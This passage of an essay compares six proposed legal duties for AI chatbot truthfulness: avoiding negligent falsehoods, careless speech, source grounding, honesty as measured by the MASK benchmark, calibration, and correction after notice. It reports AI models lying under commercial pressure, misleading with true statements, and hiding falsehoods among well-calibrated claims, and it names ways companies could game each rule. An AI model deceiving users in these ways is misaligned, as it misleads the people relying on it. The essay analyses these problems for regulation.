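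The standard does little to prevent evasion. It almost never requires a system to disclose anything, and it permits any claim with enough caveats. A chatbot could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues expect users to avoid products that add heavy caveats to every answer. That may be true of general assistants, but people rarely choose a business such as a pharmacy for its chatbot.

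### Credibility, misleading truths and capture

The proposal drew detailed criticism on online AI safety research forums. One objection was that evaluators can measure only whether their own procedure accepts a claim, which critics called credibility, and not whether the claim is true. A company that trains its model to pass the evaluation will train it to repeat the evaluators' mistakes. If the evaluators' drug reference wrongly lists a combination as safe, a chatbot that correctly warns against it loses points.

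Evans and colleagues accepted that any procedure would make errors. They wanted companies to be able to present evidence, and evaluators to treat many rulings as provisional and keep reviewing them. They also saw that the problem would grow as systems came to understand subjects better than their evaluators, who would then have to either penalize claims they could not check or let the systems say anything. In 2021, they could assume that human experts would outperform AI on almost any question, but that assumption is no longer safe.

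Critics also pointed out that a system can mislead people without stating a falsehood. Suppose a hotel pays the city for each booking made through the city's ferry assistant. The assistant might say, correctly, that many visitors miss the last boat and that rooms near the quay are filling up, but not mention that two more boats leave that evening. A ban on falsehoods could encourage such answers, because developers who still profit from persuasion would train their systems to use the methods the ban allows. The ban might also make these answers more persuasive, since users would have learned to trust the assistant.

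The paper proposes handling true but misleading statements through "truthfulness amplification", which means asking the system follow-up questions. For example, a user could ask whether an independent auditor would consider the conversation misleading, and a false "no" would be a negligent falsehood. This helps people who are suspicious, but a system that has detailed information about its users could limit its misleading statements to those who are unlikely to ask.

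*AMA on Truthful AI* (2021), a question session with Cotton-Barratt, Evans and their co-authors, addressed the worry about misplaced trust. One respondent was skeptical of leaving a problem unsolved because solving it might make people complacent, and thought it usually better to fix the problem and then deal with the side effect. That is a good reply if misleading truths do less damage than the falsehoods they replace, but they may do no less damage when a system can persuade people just as well without lying.

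The third criticism was that whoever controls the evaluators influences what AI systems may tell the public. Governments, companies and political movements would therefore all want that control. Even if none of them gained it, evaluators might hesitate to accept an unpopular truth. The paper itself warns of censorship and propaganda. It proposes limiting the rules to egregious falsehoods, keeping evaluators from relying heavily on precedent, and exploring decentralized models such as Wikipedia and prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

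Critics answered that Wikipedia also faces accusations of political bias, and that betting works only for questions that events settle fairly soon. Members of the team replied that capture is a matter of degree, since even a biased evaluator has little reason to misreport whether a doctor is trained in a certain specialty. They added that companies could choose among competing evaluators, although that might leave each political camp with its own certified chatbot.

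The team also argued that rules would probably emerge anyway. If AI systems repeatedly deceived people in new ways, governments or companies would respond, and it would be better if they had research to draw on. But according to *AMA on Truthful AI*, the team did not yet have a particular regulation it wanted adopted.

### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues are more concerned with errors that only an expert would notice. They define careless speech as text that answers a factual request, that an average user would reasonably take as factual, and that has at least one of seven faults. The text may be wrong, be one-sided, omit vital context or fail to signal uncertainty. It may also lack references, cite works that it did not draw on, or summarize its sources inaccurately.

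In December 2023, the team asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted, although he never had been. Bing's answer described a made-up scandal and linked to a *Financial Times* article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump, apparently confusing the two men. The answer was false and also misrepresented the article it cited.

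They mostly fear cumulative harms that no single person could sue over, such as damage to a language. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of the Scots-language Wikipedia by looking up individual words in a dictionary and keeping English sentence structure. Language models learn from Wikipedia, and ChatGPT later answered a request for Scots in what was essentially English with an accent.

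This is why Wachter and colleagues find so little in European Union law that would help. Human rights law mostly binds public bodies. The AI Act requires companies to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, but that does not tell them whether its answers are right. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is written for services that host other people's content, but a language model produces its own. The EU's definition of disinformation requires an intention to deceive. Liability law requires a specific injury that someone can trace to a specific fault.

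They therefore propose a new duty for companies that provide general- or single-purpose language models. Companies would have to align their models with the truth and draw on diverse and representative sources. They would report to public institutions and civil society on how they did this, and consult local people on especially contentious topics. The public would help decide how models are trained and which outputs are restricted, so that no company or government became the sole judge of truth.

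For the pharmacy's chatbot, the developer might test a sample of answers for each of the seven faults, retrain the model on the subjects where it did worst, and publish the results. The pharmacy, which offers its own product based on the model, would have to do something similar. If doctors disagreed about a treatment, the developer would ask doctors and patients which views an answer should include. An authority could check whether the developer and the pharmacy had done all this.

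A duty to "minimize" careless speech doesn't specify how much reduction is enough, so it would be hard to tell whether a developer that halved its rate of inaccurate summaries from 8% to 4% had complied. Wachter and colleagues also acknowledge that observers can justifiably disagree about whether an output is careless speech. Such disagreement is acceptable in research, but a company facing a fine needs a clearer definition. Without one, the duty would in practice require only procedures such as testing, consulting and reporting, which a company could follow without improving its answers much.

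The democratic part suits some questions better than others. A public panel can discuss which schools of thought belong in an answer about philosophy, but it can't settle whether two medicines interact. Wachter and colleagues themselves object that language models turn truth into a matter of majority opinion, and public consultation could do the same unless it were limited to questions of balance and relevance.

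They view refusals very differently from Evans and colleagues. They warn that a model that refuses to discuss genocide or violence against minorities can help erase those events from public memory. But refusing is not one of the seven faults, so the definition would have to change before the duty could cover such refusals.

### Support each claim with a source

A grounding duty would require a chatbot to cite a source that supports each factual claim. An auditor could check this without knowing whether the claim is true. If the pharmacy's chatbot cites the official product information for March, the auditor opens a saved copy and reads the passage. Checking only that the document exists is not enough, because some of the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested linked to real cases that did not support the answer.

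Some true claims have no page to cite. "No study has found an interaction" is a claim about all published research, so the chatbot would need to show where and when it searched. The rule would also need an exception for common knowledge, or answers would fill up with references for things readers already know.

The main weakness of a grounding duty is that sources can be wrong. A chatbot that recommends a fraudulent shop can cite the shop's own website. A supplement company could publish an article praising its product and have its chatbot quote the article accurately. A legislature can prevent this in a narrow field by listing acceptable sources, such as official product information for medicines, but no list could cover everything people ask a general assistant. The negligence standard from Evans and colleagues deals with bad sources more directly, by holding a company responsible for repeating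 a source's claims if it had no good reason to rely on that source.

### Do not assert what the model represents as false

An honesty duty would apply when a model has the right answer and gives a different one. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built the MASK benchmark to measure this separately from accuracy. They give a model a reason to lie, such as instructions to protect a company's reputation, and record what it states. In separate conversations without that pressure, they ask questions to find out what the model treats as true. If these answers are consistent and contradict what it said under pressure, they count that statement as a lie. They measure accuracy by comparing the same answers with the facts.

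Suppose the pharmacy instructs its chatbot to promote the chain's own cough syrup. A customer asks whether the syrup is safe with her blood pressure pills, and the chatbot says it is. If the chatbot repeatedly says the combination is dangerous when asked the same question without the instructions, its answer to the customer is a lie by this measure. If it calls the combination safe even without the instructions, its answer is honest but wrong.

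On the MASK benchmark, larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many of the leading models of early 2025 often lied under pressure. A good score on a test of factual knowledge is therefore weak evidence that a model will tell the truth when its instructions favor a falsehood.

Neutral questions show only indirectly what a model represents as true. Researchers have also tried to detect lies from a model's internal activity. *Liars' Bench* (2025) tested three detection methods, some of which used internal activity, on 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. The methods consistently missed certain kinds of lies, especially when nothing in the conversation revealed the lie. A court should not rely on such methods to decide whether a particular answer was a lie.

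A regulator could avoid the question of belief by prohibiting a company from giving instructions that make its chatbot contradict its own neutral answers on matters of fact. The evidence would be the instructions and two sets of conversations. This rule would cover the cough syrup case. It would not cover a chatbot whose developer had trained it to praise the syrup in every conversation, which is the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues described.

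MASK does not count an evasive answer as a lie, so a model could get a perfect honesty score by never answering under pressure. Evans's *Truthful and honest AI* uses a more demanding definition, under which an honest system accurately reports what it believes. A duty based on that definition would give a regulator more reason to object when a chatbot withholds a warning that it gives in neutral conversations.

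### State a justified confidence

A duty of calibration would require a company to show how confident its chatbot is and to prove, over many answers, that the chatbot's confidence is justified. Of the four duties, only this one makes hedging measurable.

Evans and colleagues explain how a calibrated system can still hide a lie. Suppose it makes nine claims that are clearly true and one that is clearly false, and gives each a confidence of 90%. Nine out of ten are right, so its calibration is perfect, but the reader is slightly too doubtful about the nine true claims and badly misled about the tenth. A Brier score, where lower is better, would reveal the problem in a sample of ten, because the system would score 0.09 when it could have scored zero. In a sample of 1,000 otherwise perfect claims, the same lie would worsen the score by less than 0.001. That penalty would be small compared with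 the gain from a lie about the safety of a sponsor's medicine.

A percentage also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A chatbot can be 70% confident after comparing ten studies or after reading one old leaflet, and only in the second case should the customer expect another search to change the answer. Evans and colleagues similarly distinguish a probability from the confidence with which a speaker asserts it. A calibration duty would be more useful if companies had to state the basis of the estimate as well as the number.

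### Correct a specific falsehood after notice

The narrowest duty begins only when someone complains. In *Large Libel Models?*, the law professor Volokh (2023) examines how American defamation law applies to AI companies. As in *Walters*, a public figure can rarely prove actual malice if nobody at the company has seen the statement. Volokh argues that this changes once a person tells the company exactly which false accusation its program is making and provides evidence, because the company then knows about it. If the company could block the accusation but does nothing, it can be liable when the program repeats it.

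Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result for Google's autocomplete in 2013, in a case that Wachter and colleagues consider the most promising precedent for the duty they propose. When people typed the name of a food supplement company's chairman, Google suggested adding "fraud" or "Scientology", though he had no connection with either. The suggestions reflected what other people had searched for, but the court found that users would still expect them to mean something. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but after a complaint it had to stop the violation and prevent similar ones.

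A notice duty avoids many of the problems of a general duty of truth, because the complaint identifies the claim, supplies the evidence and sets the date from which the company is responsible. A notice duty also has a firmer constitutional basis in the United States. Volokh argues that the First Amendment probably protects much AI output, but the existing exception for defamation still applies.

A duty to block false claims and similar ones after they are reported does not help the first victim, and people cannot report accusations they have never seen. "Similar" is also hard to define. A company that has blocked the claim that James Keene is serving a life sentence may not have anticipated that its software would call him a gun dealer. Unlike a credit bureau, the company has no file in which it can permanently correct the entry.

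Companies might also block too much. The easiest response to any complaint is to filter out the complainant's name, and a swindler could use complaints to suppress accurate warnings. A fair procedure would require complainants to provide evidence and let the company reject complaints about true statements. The company would still have little to gain from defending a true but troublesome answer.

Volokh acknowledges other drawbacks of allowing lawsuits against AI companies. Judges and juries without technical training may have to decide which designs were feasible. *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog where he published parts of the article, adds that allowing any claims will bring in many more, sound and unsound. Another post there, *The First Stab Theory*, describes perhaps the best argument for protecting the companies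 completely, that AI output is a useful first step in a user's own research. The argument fits Frederick Riehl, who had the real complaint and checked the output against it. It is less convincing for a landlord who reads that an applicant is a murderer and rents to someone else without checking.

### The six duties compared

The table sets out what an authority would need to enforce each duty and how a company might get around it.

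| Duty | Reference source | Evidence needed | Refusal | Hedging | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid negligent falsehoods | The evaluators' reading of the evidence | The answer, the information available and the performance of comparable systems | Allowed | Allowed if the caveats are clear | Mislead with true statements |
| Minimize careless speech | The facts and a representative range of sources | Tests for the seven faults and records of consultation | Not one of the faults, though Wachter and colleagues criticize some refusals | Expected where the evidence is uncertain | Follow the procedures without improving the answers |
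| Cite supporting sources | The cited document | The answer and a dated copy of the source | Allowed | Makes a claim easier to support | Choose or create a convenient source |
| Assert nothing the model represents as false | The model's own neutral answers | Conversations with and without pressure | Not a lie | Often counts as evasion, not a lie | Train the model to repeat the falsehood everywhere |
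| State a justified confidence | The outcomes of many claims | A large sample of scored answers | Allowed unless the law sets a minimum number of answers | Measurable | Hide a few serious falsehoods among many easy claims |
| Correct a falsehood after notice | The evidence in the complaint | The complaint and later answers | Complies | Not enough if the accusation remains | Block a whole name or topic |

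The ferry example shows the differences. The page supplied to the city's assistant gives the last departure as 22:00, but the schedule changed yesterday and the last ferry now leaves at 21:30.

| Duty | "22:00" | "21:30" |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid negligent falsehoods | A breach only if someone should have given the assistant the new time | No breach |
| Minimize careless speech | Careless, though one error may not breach the duty | Acceptable if it cites a live departures board; careless if it cites the page |
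| Cite supporting sources | Complies if it cites the page | Complies only if it cites a source with the new time |
| Assert nothing the model represents as false | Complies if the model trusts the page | Usually complies |
| State a justified confidence | Depends on the stated confidence and the record | Depends on the stated confidence and the record |
| Correct a falsehood after notice | A breach only if someone has already reported it | No breach |

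The answer "22:00" leaves the visitor stranded, but without further facts it does not breach any of the six duties. Under the negligence standard, the assistant would probably not be at fault, because any comparable system would have given the same answer from the same page. The city might be at fault if it could easily have connected the assistant to the live departures board.

The answer "21:30" usually passes the honesty test even if the model misread the page, because a mistake that happens to be right is not a lie. Suppose, however, that the city has told the assistant to give every departure time half an hour early so that visitors don't have to rush. The model reads 22:00, represents it as the correct time and answers "21:30". The answer is true and gets the visitor to the quay on time, but it breaches the honesty duty because the model represents a different time as correct. The same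 instruction would produce a false answer whenever the page was correct.

A single evening is not enough evidence to decide either case by calibration. If pages like this one are out of date one day in fifty, the assistant is right to be 98% confident in "22:00", and one visitor in fifty will still miss the boat. A notice duty would not compensate the first visitor who misses it either. Her complaint would protect the next visitor if the city updated the page rather than stopping the assistant from answering questions about ferries.
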